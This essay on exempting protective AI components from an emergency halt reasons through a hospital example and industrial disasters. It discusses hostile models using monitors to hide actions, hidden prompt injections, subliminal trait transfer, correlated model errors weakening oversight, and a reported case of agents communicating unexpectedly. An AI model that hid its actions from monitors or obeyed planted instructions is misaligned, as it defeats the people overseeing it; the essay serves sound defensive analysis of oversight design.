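Companies in Europe now often have an incentive to avoid calling an AI feature a safety component, because the label brings extra duties. The EU narrowed the definition in 2026. According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, features that merely assist users or optimise performance no longer count automatically as high-risk, provided that their failure doesn't endanger health or safety. Ståhl and Romani warn that narrowing the definition further could exclude AI-supported braking. A company might tell one regulator that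 its monitoring tool is only an aid to users, and tell another during a halt that the tool is too important to switch off.

A halt rule could discourage companies from claiming the exemption for ordinary tools by offering it only to those that had already accepted the duties that apply to safety software. Few companies would accept such duties for a tool that drafts invoices. The Machinery Regulation has examples of what these duties might be. It counts software that performs safety functions as a safety component, and it requires an outside body to assess safety components that use machine learning to change their own behaviour. Manufacturers must also keep records of such software's safety decisions for a year.

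### Separate construction and limited powers

The best reply to the objection is to judge a protective component by how it was built and what it can do, as well as by its purpose. Fire pumps already have to meet such conditions. The National Electrical Code requires builders to keep a pump's supply wires independent of all other wiring and use them only for the pump system. Where the wires run through a building, they need protection such as two inches of concrete or an enclosure that resists fire for two hours. A fault elsewhere is then unlikely to reach the pump, and nobody can use the pump's privileged supply to keep the lifts or the lights on.

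An AI component is separately constructed if its developer did not make it from the halted model or train it on that model's output. Separate construction lowers q, the chance that the component shares the fault. Limits on the component's powers lower H, the harm it does if it is faulty. These limits are especially valuable because H is usually the hardest quantity to estimate. An official who can't tell how a component might fail can still check that it has no permission to change a prescription.

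The dose check only gives warnings, but if the pharmacy releases every prescription that draws no warning, the lack of a warning amounts to approval. That is one way a faulty check could cause the 400 injuries in the earlier example. In that example, rechecking high-risk prescriptions by hand cut S to 0.4, which was a reason to turn off a check with a q of 0.3%. But if pharmacists do the same rechecking while the check stays on, they no longer release a dangerous dose just because it drew no warning. Suppose this cuts H from 400 to 20. The threshold for q is then 2% (0.4 ÷ 20), so the check can stay on as an added safeguard. It would still have to stop if investigators confirmed the frontier model's fault and q rose to 3%.

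The limits have to come from outside the component. A database account that can only read records protects them much better than a written instruction telling a model not to alter them, which a hidden instruction might override. The Machinery Regulation likewise requires the control systems of autonomous machines to keep the machines within a defined task and movement space, and forbids changes to their settings that could create a hazard, even while the machines are learning. An exempted AI component should also stop learning during a halt, so that it remains the component the regulator approved.

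Supporters of a full halt worry most about monitoring software, which a hostile AI system could use to hide its actions. If a monitor can only read data and raise alarms, the system could do little else with it, but the monitor could still give false reassurance. The hospital could guard against this by keeping a second record that the system cannot edit, such as a log of network traffic from separate equipment.

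Rollback tools are harder to limit because they must be able to overwrite records. An attacker who controlled one could erase a week of genuine prescriptions. The network could restrict the tool to restoring copies made before the fault appeared, keep a copy of whatever it replaces, and require two staff to approve each use. Those steps would slow the repair, and some patients might wait longer for a corrected appointment.

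### The hospital's classifier and log store

Whether the safety classifier can stay on depends first on how the developer built it. A probe would stop with the frontier model anyway. A fine-tuned copy of the frontier model fails the condition that the classifier be built separately, so it should stop too. A small model trained separately could pass if tests show that it doesn't follow the same hidden instructions.

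The classifier should also be able only to pass a request to the older model or send it to a nurse. An attacker who fooled it could then get a bad request through to the older model, but couldn't use the classifier to write to the appointment book. Sending blocked requests to a nurse, rather than discarding them, also protects patients from false alarms, which could otherwise make a message about chest pain disappear.

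The classifier should stay on only while the older model is handling triage. If the classifier has to stop, the older model should stop too. The hospital would lose its triage advice for a second time that night, but nurses would not be relying on unscreened advice from the older model. The Machinery Regulation has a similar rule for power failures, requiring a machine's protective devices to remain fully effective or give a stop command.

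The log store qualifies for an exemption more easily because it contains no model and staff can set it to accept new entries without changing or deleting old ones. When the halt begins, staff would remove the frontier model's permission to write to it and move the existing records to a separate copy. The older model's requests and answers would go into a new, empty section, where investigators could read them the next morning.

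The exemption should cover storage only. Someone will probably want an AI tool to search the old records for hidden instructions, which also serves a protective purpose, but the tool might obey any instructions it finds. Investigators can start with an ordinary text search, which can't follow instructions. If that isn't enough, they can use a language model on an isolated computer with no access to the hospital's other systems.

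## Whether a component's independence can be proved

People who would halt everything and people who would exempt independent components disagree mainly about q, the chance that a component shares or carries the fault. If an operator can show that q is tiny, stopping the component is rarely worth the harm. Without such evidence, an exemption is a guess. Those who want to keep protective functions running must also estimate q, because a monitor with the same fault as the model it watches may protect nobody.

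Nobody can prove that two components will never fail together. It is more realistic to look for evidence that q is below S ÷ H, which was 0.5% for the hospital's dose check in the first invented example.

### How one cause defeats a backup

Suppose a hospital has two emergency generators, and each fails to start in 1% of power cuts. If the failures are unrelated, both generators fail in one power cut in 10,000 (0.01 × 0.01). But if they share a fuel tank, dirty fuel can stop both at once. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, from the train maker Alstom and Mälardalen University in Sweden, describe how such common-cause failures threaten safety systems that rely on redundancy (several parts that can do the same job).

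Engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model. Each of two parts fails with probability p, and a share β (beta) of those failures comes from a cause that strikes both. The shared cause therefore occurs with probability βp. Each part also fails for its own reasons with probability (1 − β)p, and the chance that both do so by coincidence is the square of that. Adding the two gives

P(both) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

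With p = 0.01, the results are as follows.

| β | Chance that both fail | Compared with unrelated failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | the same |
| 0.5% | 0.00015 | 1.5 times |
| 5% | 0.0006 | 6 times |
| 50% | 0.005 | 50 times |

Even a small β matters because independent failures rarely coincide. It also limits how much extra backups can help. Three unrelated generators would all fail in one power cut in a million. With a shared fuel tank and a β of 5%, all three would fail in at least 500 in a million, and adding a fourth would hardly help.

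β can also stand in for the part of q that comes from sharing a fault. Once investigators confirm that the frontier model has failed, β is the chance that the same cause has struck the other component. For the dose check, a β of 5% would be ten times the 0.5% threshold.

The beta factor model is crude because it assumes that a common cause disables every component in the group, as PTC's software manual explains on its page *Beta Factor Model*. A hidden instruction, though, might mislead both of the hospital's triage models when worded one way and only the newer one when worded another way. The beta factor model also needs a value for β. Makers of pumps and valves can draw on decades of failure records, but records of software failing in two places from one cause are scarce.

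### What safety standards accept

ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, distinguishes "freedom from interference" from "independence". Freedom from interference means that a failure in one element can't cascade into another and violate a safety requirement. Independence also requires that no single cause can make both elements fail. In the hospital, a permission that keeps the frontier model out of the pharmacy database supports freedom from interference, but it doesn't protect against a mistake that both the frontier model and the dose check learned from the same records.

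To show freedom from interference, engineers look for specific ways one program could disrupt another, such as overwriting its memory, using up the processor's time, or sending it late or corrupted data. An AI component can cause the same problems. If the frontier model and the dose check share a computer, a flood of triage requests could delay a dose warning until after the pharmacist has released the prescription.

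IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, treats programs on one computer as dependent by default. If some have stricter safety requirements than others, the developer must build all of them to the strictest level or show that they are independent in both memory and timing.

The standard also has a checklist for estimating β. Engineers award points for measures such as separate cables, different technologies and different designers. For the electronics that make decisions, the best score gives a β of 0.5% and the worst gives 5%, so even the best score would leave the dose check at its threshold, not below it. The checklist covers only hardware. Two copies of a program contain the same bugs even when they run on separate hardware, so for software the standard relies on how carefully the developer designed and tested it.

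Exemptions can still be justified, because an operator who limits what a component can do needs less proof that it is independent. In the earlier example, the threshold rises to 2% when pharmacists recheck high-risk prescriptions by hand while the dose check stays on.

Nuclear regulators go further and ask what happens if independence fails. US rules require reactor designers to separate the protection system, which shuts the reactor down, from the control system, which runs it from day to day. The two may share some parts, such as a sensor, but if a shared part fails or is removed, the remaining equipment must still meet all the requirements for protection. In a digital protection system with several identical channels, one software fault could disable every channel at once, so the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally requires designers to show that the plant could cope with such a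 fault or to provide a different means of protection.

The hospital could do the same with its older triage model. It could assume that the model has the fault and check whether nurses would catch the resulting mistakes, instead of trying to prove that the model is free of the fault. If nurses would catch them, the older model can stay on even if q is high.

Using a different design team helps less than one might hope. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers separately write software to one specification, then ran a million tests on each version. The programs failed together far more often than independent programs would have, because different programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult inputs.

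### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha, an oil and gas platform in the North Sea, exploded on 6 July 1988, and 167 people died. *Piper Alpha* (Macleod and Richardson, 2018) draws on Lord Cullen's public inquiry, which concluded that the first explosion probably began with a leak of as little as 30 kg of condensate, a liquid that was mostly propane. Much of the later destruction depended on fuel from elsewhere.

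Pipelines joined Piper Alpha to two other production platforms, Tartan and Claymore. Both could run with Piper Alpha shut down, so an engineer who tested only for that would have called them independent.

Oil from the Piper Alpha, Tartan and Claymore platforms flowed into one export line to a terminal in Orkney. The emergency valve that should have sealed Piper Alpha off from that line appears not to have closed tightly. Oil from Tartan and Claymore then flowed backwards onto the burning platform. Macleod and Richardson describe how it flooded one floor, spilled onto the floor below and burned around the gas pipelines. At about 22:20, twenty minutes after the first explosion, the gas line from Tartan burst and released gas at about 3 tonnes a second. Tartan began to shut down oil production only at about 22:40, and Claymore only at about 23:00.

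Stopping the oil sooner would probably have made a difference, because the oil fire broke the gas lines. The gas lines held so much gas that the other platforms almost certainly could not have emptied them in time. A manager on Claymore would have needed to know which connections mattered.

Accounts differ on why the managers kept producing. Macleod and Richardson blame the first explosions, which cut communications between the platforms. Other accounts describe managers who were reluctant to stop without approval from shore. Road Safety Education Victoria's teaching sheet *SS4U Module 1 Tutorial case study Piper Alpha* blames company pressure to maintain production, but the Macleod and Richardson article it lists as a source makes no such claim. The weakness common to all these explanations is that the managers needed information or permission before they could stop, and the emergency had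 made both hard to get. A standing instruction to stop exporting oil whenever a connected platform went silent would have required neither.

Cullen criticised the preparation more than the decisions made on the night of the disaster. The energy secretary told MPs that Cullen had found senior managers at Occidental, Piper Alpha's operator, too easily satisfied that safety was being maintained (Hansard, 1990). Workers and managers on the platform lacked adequate training for a major emergency. Larken (1995), a specialist in emergency command, quotes Cullen's view that lives may depend on the decisions of the manager in charge of a platform.

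In a 2018 speech covered in The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left no stone unturned*, Cullen recalled that management had rejected isolation valves on the seabed as impractical and relied on the emergency shutdown valves instead. In effect, managers assumed that the barrier between the platform and its pipelines would work, and had no second barrier if it did not.

The explosion was also a common-cause failure on the platform itself. Piper Alpha's builders had designed it for oil. When Occidental later added gas equipment, it put the new machinery beside the control room and below the electrical power, radio and living quarters. One explosion wrecked the control room and the radio room almost at once. Designers had planned for fire, but nobody properly revisited the plan when gas brought a risk of explosion. An AI component can lose its independence in the same way when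 a developer adds a tool or moves two services onto one server.

Britain responded by putting the burden of proof on operators. Cullen recommended that each one present a "safety case" to the regulator, which Hansard (1991) describes as a demonstration that the company has identified and controlled the major hazards and can get people to safety. A developer or hospital could make a similar case for each component it wants to exempt from a halt.

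### How often language models make the same mistakes

Valves and cables can separate two platforms, but two language models can share a fault even with no connection between them. The best evidence on this comes from testing whether two models that both get an exam question wrong choose the same wrong answer.

Different models often make the same mistakes. Besides the 71 models described earlier, Kim and colleagues compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average, compared with about 13% if they had chosen at random. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that failed the same questions about Colombian law gave the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

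A model's maker is a poor guide to its independence. In the 71-model comparison, one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A hospital that bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing on those questions. Company, model design, size and accuracy together explained only 34% to 62% of the variation in shared errors across the study's three datasets, so an official who knew all four facts about two models would still have to test them.

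These percentages measure whether two failing models fail in the same way. They are not values of β, which also depends on how often the models fail at the same time. The Colombian study also gives some evidence of how often models fail together: all 15 models were wrong on 1.6% of the questions. If each model had independently been wrong on half the questions, all 15 would have been wrong together on only 0.003% of them, and most of the models were probably wrong on far fewer than half. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) similarly found that all 37 models in its sample were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions.

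Part of this overlap arises because some questions are hard for everyone or have badly written answers, but it can still be harmful. Patients with unusual symptoms are also hard for everyone to assess, so the hospital's older model is likely to struggle with the same patients as the newer one.

Combining several models doesn't reliably solve the problem. A majority vote of the 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. The vote often went wrong because models with the same misconception outvoted those without it.

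Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure that allows for the fact that accurate models agree often just by being right. In its simplest form, two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time should both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9² + 0.1²). Suppose the real figure is 91%. The models have then covered half of the distance between 82% and complete agreement, and their similarity is

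(0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82) = 0.5

A score of 0 means that the models agree as often as unrelated models would, and 1 is the maximum. The full version also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for the probability each model gives to every option. Using this measure, Goel and colleagues found that leading models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Kim and colleagues found the same trend with a different measure. If it continues, a more capable backup could also be less independent.

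Similar models are also poor at catching each other's mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the written answers of 39 others without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between score and similarity. Adjusting for accuracy shrank the effect but did not eliminate it. In one case, a large Qwen model rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a more accurate model from another family 67% correct. This gives the hospital a reason to distrust a safety classifier from the same family as the model it screens, even if the classifier runs on its own server.

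These are still exam results, and they don't show how likely two models are to obey the same hidden instructions.

### Earlier versions and derived models as fallbacks

A model derived from the halted one should start with a very high presumed q. Its developer copied the halted model's weights and adjusted some of them, so the fault may remain. In data from Kim and colleagues, a Meta model that could process images and a related text model gave the same wrong answer on 97% of the questions that both missed. They attribute this to the first model being built on a related text-only model.

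Traits can also pass between models through training data that looks harmless. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises an experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the teacher's output. The student sometimes became fond of cats too. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in several OpenAI models, and it appeared mainly when the teacher and student started from the same base model.

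The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added numbers and leaves the original weights unchanged. If that is right, the risk may be lower for developers who fine-tune in other ways. Either way, an official can't rule out a shared trait by reading the training data. The developer has to disclose which model produced the data, which base model the student started from and how the student was trained.

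The dose check is a small model with a different base, so this hidden kind of transfer is less likely, but the check could still learn ordinary mistakes from records that the frontier model labelled.

An earlier version is a harder case than a derived model, because the developer may have introduced the fault after that version's release. If investigators trace the hidden-instruction problem to a training run from last month, last year's model didn't go through that run. But if the fault came from an older dataset or from how such models generally handle text, the older model probably has it too. Until investigators know the source, the developer should test the older model for the specific fault, and the hospital should not rely on the version number to show that the older model is unaffected.

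The most independent fallback is often the simplest. Neither a printed triage chart nor a nurse with a telephone and a list of urgent symptoms can obey a hidden instruction. Both are slower than a model, but a hospital that keeps them ready doesn't need to prove that its fallback is independent.

### What could count as proof

A dependency map is a useful starting point. It lists everything each component needs and everything that can reach it. The dose check's map would include its data feeds, staff accounts, login service, cloud provider and the source of its training labels. A map helps an official find channels to close and shared suppliers to question.

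A map of a system's connections can only include those that someone knows about. A map based on the intended design would have shown OpenAI's agents as separate, although METR found in August 2026 that they had communicated. Even an accurate map can fail if the people who need it don't see it. On Piper Alpha, workers had removed a safety valve from a pump and recorded this on a permit. But staff kept suspended permits in the safety office, away from the control room, and filed them by trade instead of location. The operators who restarted the pump apparently didn't know that the valve was missing. A hospital's night manager has to be able to see on the map what is connected to the dose check, without searching three departments' records.

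Separate credentials and hosting close many of the channels between components. If the dose check has its own accounts and server, someone who takes over the frontier model's accounts can't use them to log in to the pharmacy system. But the two servers may still belong to the same cloud provider and depend on one login service, and a single administrator may hold the passwords to both. Separate hosting also doesn't change a model's training, so it is no evidence that the older triage model lacks the newer one's fault.

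In a disconnection drill, staff switch off the frontier model and see what still works. The drill gives direct evidence of operational independence and often reveals connections missing from the map. But a short drill can mislead. If the dose check keeps a day of patient data in memory, it will pass a one-hour test and fail on the second day of a real halt. Drills also tend to happen on quiet days. During the Piper Alpha fire, a nearby support vessel with powerful firefighting equipment drew so much electricity that it lost almost all its power for several minutes. Its crew then opened so many water cannons that the pressure fell too low for the pump's discharge valve to open. Macleod and Richardson point out that nobody had tested the vessel's systems in such extreme conditions.

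Fault injection means creating a fault on purpose and tracking where it spreads. Testers could put a harmless hidden instruction in an invented patient's message, such as "add the word *blue* to your answer", and check whether it affects the older model or remains in the log store. Once investigators know what a fault is, this is the only method here that can test directly whether two models share it.

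If a model obeys a fraction r of hidden instructions, the chance that it ignores all n test instructions is (1 − r)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when r ≈ 3 ÷ n, so after 600 tests without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that the model obeys fewer than 0.5% of such instructions. To get below 0.1% at the same confidence, they need 3,000 tests without a failure.

The result applies only to instructions like those in the tests. Attackers can choose other wording, and a model that obeys only one instruction in 200 will probably obey at least one if an attacker sends several hundred. A model may also behave better if it can tell that it is being tested. Fault injection is therefore more useful for disqualifying components than for proving them independent. If the older model obeys a planted instruction, it should not be exempted.

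An outside auditor has less incentive than the operator to overlook problems. For the most demanding safety functions, IEC 61508 calls for assessors from a separate organisation. But an auditor usually sees only a sample. British officials inspected the Piper Alpha oil platform in June 1987 and again in June 1988, weeks before the explosion. Cullen, who led the inquiry, found that the officials' conclusions contrasted strikingly with the evidence presented there, according to Oil & Gas Journal (1990).

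Auditors of AI systems may also depend on the technology they are supposed to check. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that METR's investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the Hugging Face attack, because they had far too much data to read by hand in the time available. They noticed no lies in the model's analysis but were not confident that they would have detected any. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants companies to log incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones or at least review the company's investigation. Such logs would give auditors a record of past isolation failures, which is better evidence about q than a diagram.

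Several kinds of evidence are stronger than one only if their errors are unrelated. Suppose the map, the drill and the audit would each miss a particular connection 10% of the time. If their errors are independent, all three miss it once in 1,000 cases. But if the engineer who drew the map also uses it to plan the drill, and the auditor checks only the connections on the map, the chance that all three miss it can be close to 10%. The hospital could reduce this risk by having the auditor build a second map from recorded network traffic and choose what to disconnect in the drill. Network traffic doesn't show what two models learned in training, so the older triage model would still have to pass tests for the fault itself.

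## Whether halting one part can raise total harm

To decide whether to stop a component, an official needs both a reliable estimate of q and an estimate of S, the harm of stopping the component once its fallback is in use. S is easy to underestimate because the harm often appears far from the stopped component.

Evidence on whether halting one part can raise total harm comes from accident reports, risk models and population studies. Accident reports can show step by step how stopping a part hurt people, but not how often this happens, because investigators rarely examine halts that go well. Risk models compare the harm from stopping a part with the harm from keeping it running, but their results depend on assumptions about rare failures. Population studies can reveal deaths that don't appear in accident reports, but researchers have to separate the effect of a halt from the effects of other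 changes at the time.

### The runaway train at Lac-Mégantic

On the night of 5 July 2013, a locomotive engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million litres of crude oil on a slope at Nantes, Quebec, about seven miles uphill from the town of Lac-Mégantic. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* reconstructs what happened next from the train's event recorder.

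Two sets of brakes held the train. The hand brakes were mechanical and stayed on without power, but the locomotives' air brakes needed compressed air, which the train could replace only while an engine was running. The engineer set seven hand brakes, left the lead engine running and shut down the other four. He tested the hand brakes while the locomotives' air brakes were still on, so he could not tell from the test that the hand brakes alone were too weak.

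The train needed about 146,700 pounds of braking force to stay in place. The hand brakes supplied about 48,600 pounds, a third of what was needed, and the air brakes supplied another 215,500. Then the lead locomotive, which had been smoking all evening, caught fire. Firefighters shut down its engine at 23:58, which cut off the fuel and put the fire out. Air began to leak from the brakes at about 1 pound per square inch (psi) per minute. An hour later, the air brakes supplied only 97,400 pounds, and the total had fallen to 146,000. The train rolled downhill, reached 65 miles per hour and derailed in the centre of Lac-Mégantic at 01:15. The fires and explosions killed 47 people.

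The firefighters were right to stop the engine. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Investigation findings in the July 2013 rail accident in Lac-Mégantic, Quebec* (2014), they had to shut it down to cut off the oil feeding the fire, and they followed the railway's instructions. If a rule had exempted the engine because it powered the brakes, the engine would have kept burning.

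The train had no other source of air. The railway didn't call an engineer back to start a second locomotive, partly because he would then have needed more rest and the train would have left late the next morning. The traffic controller knew that no engine was running but assumed that the hand brakes were enough.

Several backups could have made up for this. Two of the rear locomotives could restart themselves when air pressure fell, but the engineer had shut them down completely, unaware of an instruction to leave such locomotives running. A safety device on the lead locomotive could have applied the brakes when firefighters cut the electrical power, but it wasn't wired to do so. The train's automatic brakes came on only if air escaped at about 3 psi per minute or faster, and the leak was slower than that.

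The two rear locomotives are the closest example of independent parts being wrongly stopped. They had nothing to do with the fire and, if left running, could have kept the brakes on. But the engineer shut them down while parking the train, before the fire started, so the mistake was in how he parked it rather than in how anyone responded to the fault.

A hospital could have a similar gradual failure. Suppose the frontier model updates patients' weights in the pharmacy system from nurses' notes. After a halt, the dose check keeps running, but the weights go out of date and its warnings become less reliable every day. Because the decline is gradual and produces no error message, a short drill would not reveal it.

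### The cooling valves at Fukushima

A cooling system at Fukushima Daiichi Unit 1 stopped in March 2011 because its designers had prepared for a different emergency. The reactor had an isolation condenser, which carries steam through pipes surrounded by cool water. The steam condenses and flows back down to the reactor without pumps. According to the American Nuclear Society, the cool water lasts about eight hours before someone has to refill it. The system needs almost no power, but its valves have to be open.

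The reactor shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and the condenser started. Operators then switched it off and on to keep the reactor from cooling too quickly. Less than an hour later, the tsunami flooded the plant's power supplies, including those for the circuits that checked the condenser's pipes for breaks. Because a broken pipe would release radioactive steam, these circuits treated a loss of power as a break and signalled the condenser's valves to close. The Science Council of Japan (2017) estimates that the valves closed almost completely and that the condenser did not work from then on. The plant's managers believed for hours that it was still cooling the reactor.

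The cause is not completely certain. According to Modern Power Systems, the plant's operator, Tepco, concluded that the condenser had essentially worked as intended after the earthquake and stopped when the tsunami hit. Tepco thought the valves were part of the cause, but that a build-up of hydrogen might also have contributed. Even if the valves had been open, the condenser might only have delayed the meltdown unless workers had found a way to refill it.

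Fukushima shows a weakness of deciding in advance which parts an emergency stop should leave running. The valves are safer closed when a pipe breaks but safer open when the pipes are intact and every other means of cooling has lost power, and the circuits could not distinguish the two situations.

An AI halt rule could make the same mistake by stopping every component whose monitor stops reporting. If the hospital's network failed, the rule would turn off the dose check because nobody could confirm it was working, just as pharmacists lost their other records. One remedy is to give the dose check a second signal that doesn't use the network, such as a status light in the pharmacy. A designer might also let the dose check run unmonitored for a few hours if it can only issue warnings.

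### Power cuts and gas supplies in Texas

In February 2021, a winter storm shut down so many power plants in Texas that the grid nearly collapsed. *The February 2021 Cold Weather Outages in Texas* (2021), a joint report by the federal energy regulator (FERC) and the grid reliability organisation (NERC), found that an average of 34,000 megawatts of generating capacity was unavailable for more than two days. That is nearly half of Texas's peak demand that winter.

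The state's grid operator, ERCOT, ordered utilities to cut off customers to match demand to supply. The cuts reached 20,000 megawatts. More than 4.5 million people lost power, some for as long as four days, according to American City & County's *Federal report highlights Texas grid failures*. More than 200 people died because of the storm, according to FOX Weather's *Texas blackouts caused by frozen power generators, gas facilities*, but that total includes deaths that would have occurred even without the power cuts.

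Some of the cuts made the shortage worse. Many Texas power plants burn natural gas, and many of the wells, pumps and processing plants that supply them need electricity. Cutting power to a gas facility could therefore leave a power plant without fuel, reducing the electricity supply and requiring more cuts. FERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021) found that most of the gas facilities it surveyed were not on their utilities' lists of critical customers.

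This loop occurred, but it was probably not the main cause of the blackouts. FERC attributed 43.3% of the fall in gas production to freezing temperatures and weather, and 21.5% to power losses at gas facilities. The second figure includes both deliberate cuts and damage such as fallen power lines. Because the two happened at the same time, investigators could not determine how much the deliberate cuts contributed.

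The final report attributed 31.4% of power plant failures to fuel problems, and 87% of those involved gas. If 21.5% of the gas problems came from lost power, the loop accounts for roughly 6% of the failures (0.314 × 0.87 × 0.215), and the deliberate cuts account for less. This calculation mixes a share of power plant failures with a share of lost gas, so the true figure could be considerably higher or lower.

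Texas also has unusually good evidence of the harm that a halt prevented. The grid's frequency, normally 60 hertz, stayed below 59.4 hertz for more than four minutes early on 15 February. After nine minutes at that level, power plants could have started disconnecting to avoid damage, and the whole grid might have failed for days or weeks. ERCOT had to cut power to someone, but including gas facilities was a mistake because utilities could have cut off other customers instead.

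That makes Texas the best case here for an exemption, though not one based on independence. The gas facilities and the power plants depended on each other, which is why cutting off the gas facilities was so damaging. The gas facilities deserved protection because of what they supplied, and Texas later set up a register of such facilities.

Each exemption increases the burden on everyone else. Suppose a utility has 60 unprotected circuits and must keep 20 of them off at any time. If it rotates the cuts, each circuit is off for a third of the time. If it then protects another 20 circuits, the remaining 40 are off for half the time. During the storm, some utilities had so few circuits available for cuts that they could not rotate the outages, and the same homes stayed cold for days.

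### Robotaxis in San Francisco's blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation caused a blackout in San Francisco. Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reports that it knocked out traffic lights across a third of the city. Driverless taxis from Waymo, a sister company of Google, stopped in intersections and blocked main roads. In *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout?* (Mondros and Harrison-Caldwell, 2025), a city official said the cars had impeded emergency vehicles.

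Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. A car may also ask the company's staff to confirm that it is safe to proceed. In a statement reproduced by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, Waymo said that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but that a surge of requests had created a backlog and delayed some answers.

Such backlogs can grow quickly. If staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 90 arrive, 300 cars will be waiting after ten minutes, and the next one will wait five minutes for an answer. On an ordinary day with 50 requests a minute, hardly any car would wait. The cars all rely on the same staff, so they are not independent, even though each has its own sensors and computer.

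Waiting for an answer is a reasonable safe state for one car at one junction, but when many cars wait at once, they block ambulances and each other. Stanford CIS points out that staff may need to move some cars before others can leave, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle separately.

Waymo suspended its service that evening. A spokesperson told Mission Local (2025) that the company wanted to keep riders safe and give emergency crews clear access. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo directed the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. This was a much better way to stop, similar to keeping a machine powered until it has come to a controlled halt. The service resumed the next day. Waymo later announced an update that would give its cars more information about regional power cuts, as Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After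 Major Power Failure* (2025) reported.

The blackout is a reason for regulators to require a tested way to clear the roads and to ask how many cars will need help at once, but it is not a reason to exempt robotaxis from a halt. Hospitals should likewise ask how many wards will need the same fallback at once. A duty doctor who can advise two nurses an hour by telephone is an adequate fallback for one ward, but not for 20 wards that lose the triage model at the same time.

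### Shutting down a reactor with weak cooling

Nuclear regulators have tried to calculate when shutting down a reactor is more dangerous than keeping it running. US rules normally require a reactor to shut down if safety equipment fails and the operator can't repair it within a set time. But a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, so the rule can force operators to rely on the equipment that has failed.

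The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up this problem after a reactor called McGuire Unit 1 lost part of its emergency cooling in 1982. NRC's *Issue 59* examines a different type of reactor that has lost two emergency cooling systems. Continuing to run the reactor was safer than shutting it down immediately if the outage lasted one day, but not if it lasted two. The core-damage frequency was 3.5 in a million per year with an immediate shutdown, 2.2 in a million with continued operation during a one-day outage, and 4.3 in a million with continued operation during a two-day outage.

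That result depends on how often a shutdown interrupts the reactor's normal supply of water. The analysis assumed that this happens in 0.25% of shutdowns, compared with a 0.16% chance of losing the supply on any day of normal operation. The data for the 0.25% figure were poor, and doubling or halving it could change the result. The NRC also divided the results for both options by 30 because the industry considered the underlying data far too pessimistic. This made both options look safer but didn't change which one was better.

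Mankamo, Kim and Samanta (1993), in *Technical Specification Action Statements Requiring Shutdown*, made a more detailed comparison for Grand Gulf, a nuclear plant in Mississippi. They calculated the two risks as follows:

Risk of running on = f × t

Risk of shutting down = Σ P(event during shutdown) × P(core damage if the event occurs)

Here f is the yearly frequency of core damage while the equipment is broken, and t is the average repair time in years. The sum covers events such as the loss of outside power. When two of the three sets of pumps in the plant's service-water system fail, for example, f is 3.3 in 10,000 and the repair takes about half a day, or 1/730 of a year. The risk of keeping the plant running is therefore about 4.5 in 10 million. The risk of shutting it down is 9.6 in 10 million, about twice as high.

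Mankamo and colleagues compared failures in two systems. The service-water system cools other safety equipment, including emergency generators. The other system removes leftover heat from the reactor.

| Failed equipment | Increase in core-damage frequency if the plant runs on | Risk of shutting down compared with running on | Repair time after which shutting down is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of service-water pumps | 7 times | 2.5 times | About 3 days |
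| Two sets | 160 times | 2.1 times | About 3 days |
| Three sets | 3,600 times | 3.0 times | About 14 days |
| One set of heat-removal pumps | 1.1 times | 1.9 times | About 2 days |
| Two sets | 1.7 times | 6.8 times | About 6 days |

For a repair of average length, shutting down was riskier than continuing to run in every case. The risk from shutting down rises sharply while the plant changes state, then falls as the fuel produces less heat. The risk from continuing to run is steadier and adds up each day, so shutting down becomes the safer choice if the repair takes long enough.

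The ratios alone can mislead because they don't show how large the risks are. With both sets of heat-removal pumps out, shutting down is 6.8 times as risky as continuing to run, but the risk is only about 4 in 100 million. With all three sets of service-water pumps out, the ratio is 3.0, but the risk of shutting down is 3.3 in 100,000, hundreds of times higher. Mankamo and colleagues cautioned that the service-water differences might be smaller than the uncertainty in their estimates.

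The model also excluded fires and floods, which may matter more when a reactor is running, and did not cover in detail the mistakes workers might make during a shutdown. It assumed that a test had shown the remaining pumps did not share the fault. It also left out an alternative cooling system that Grand Gulf could use once the reactor was cold. When Mankamo and colleagues included that system, shutting down could become the better choice.

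They advised using the first day to diagnose the failure and test the remaining pumps. If two or three sets of service-water pumps had failed and the operator could not repair one by the end of the second day, the shutdown should begin at the end of the first day. Waiting longer would expose the plant to the risk of running with weak cooling as well as the risk of shutting down with it.

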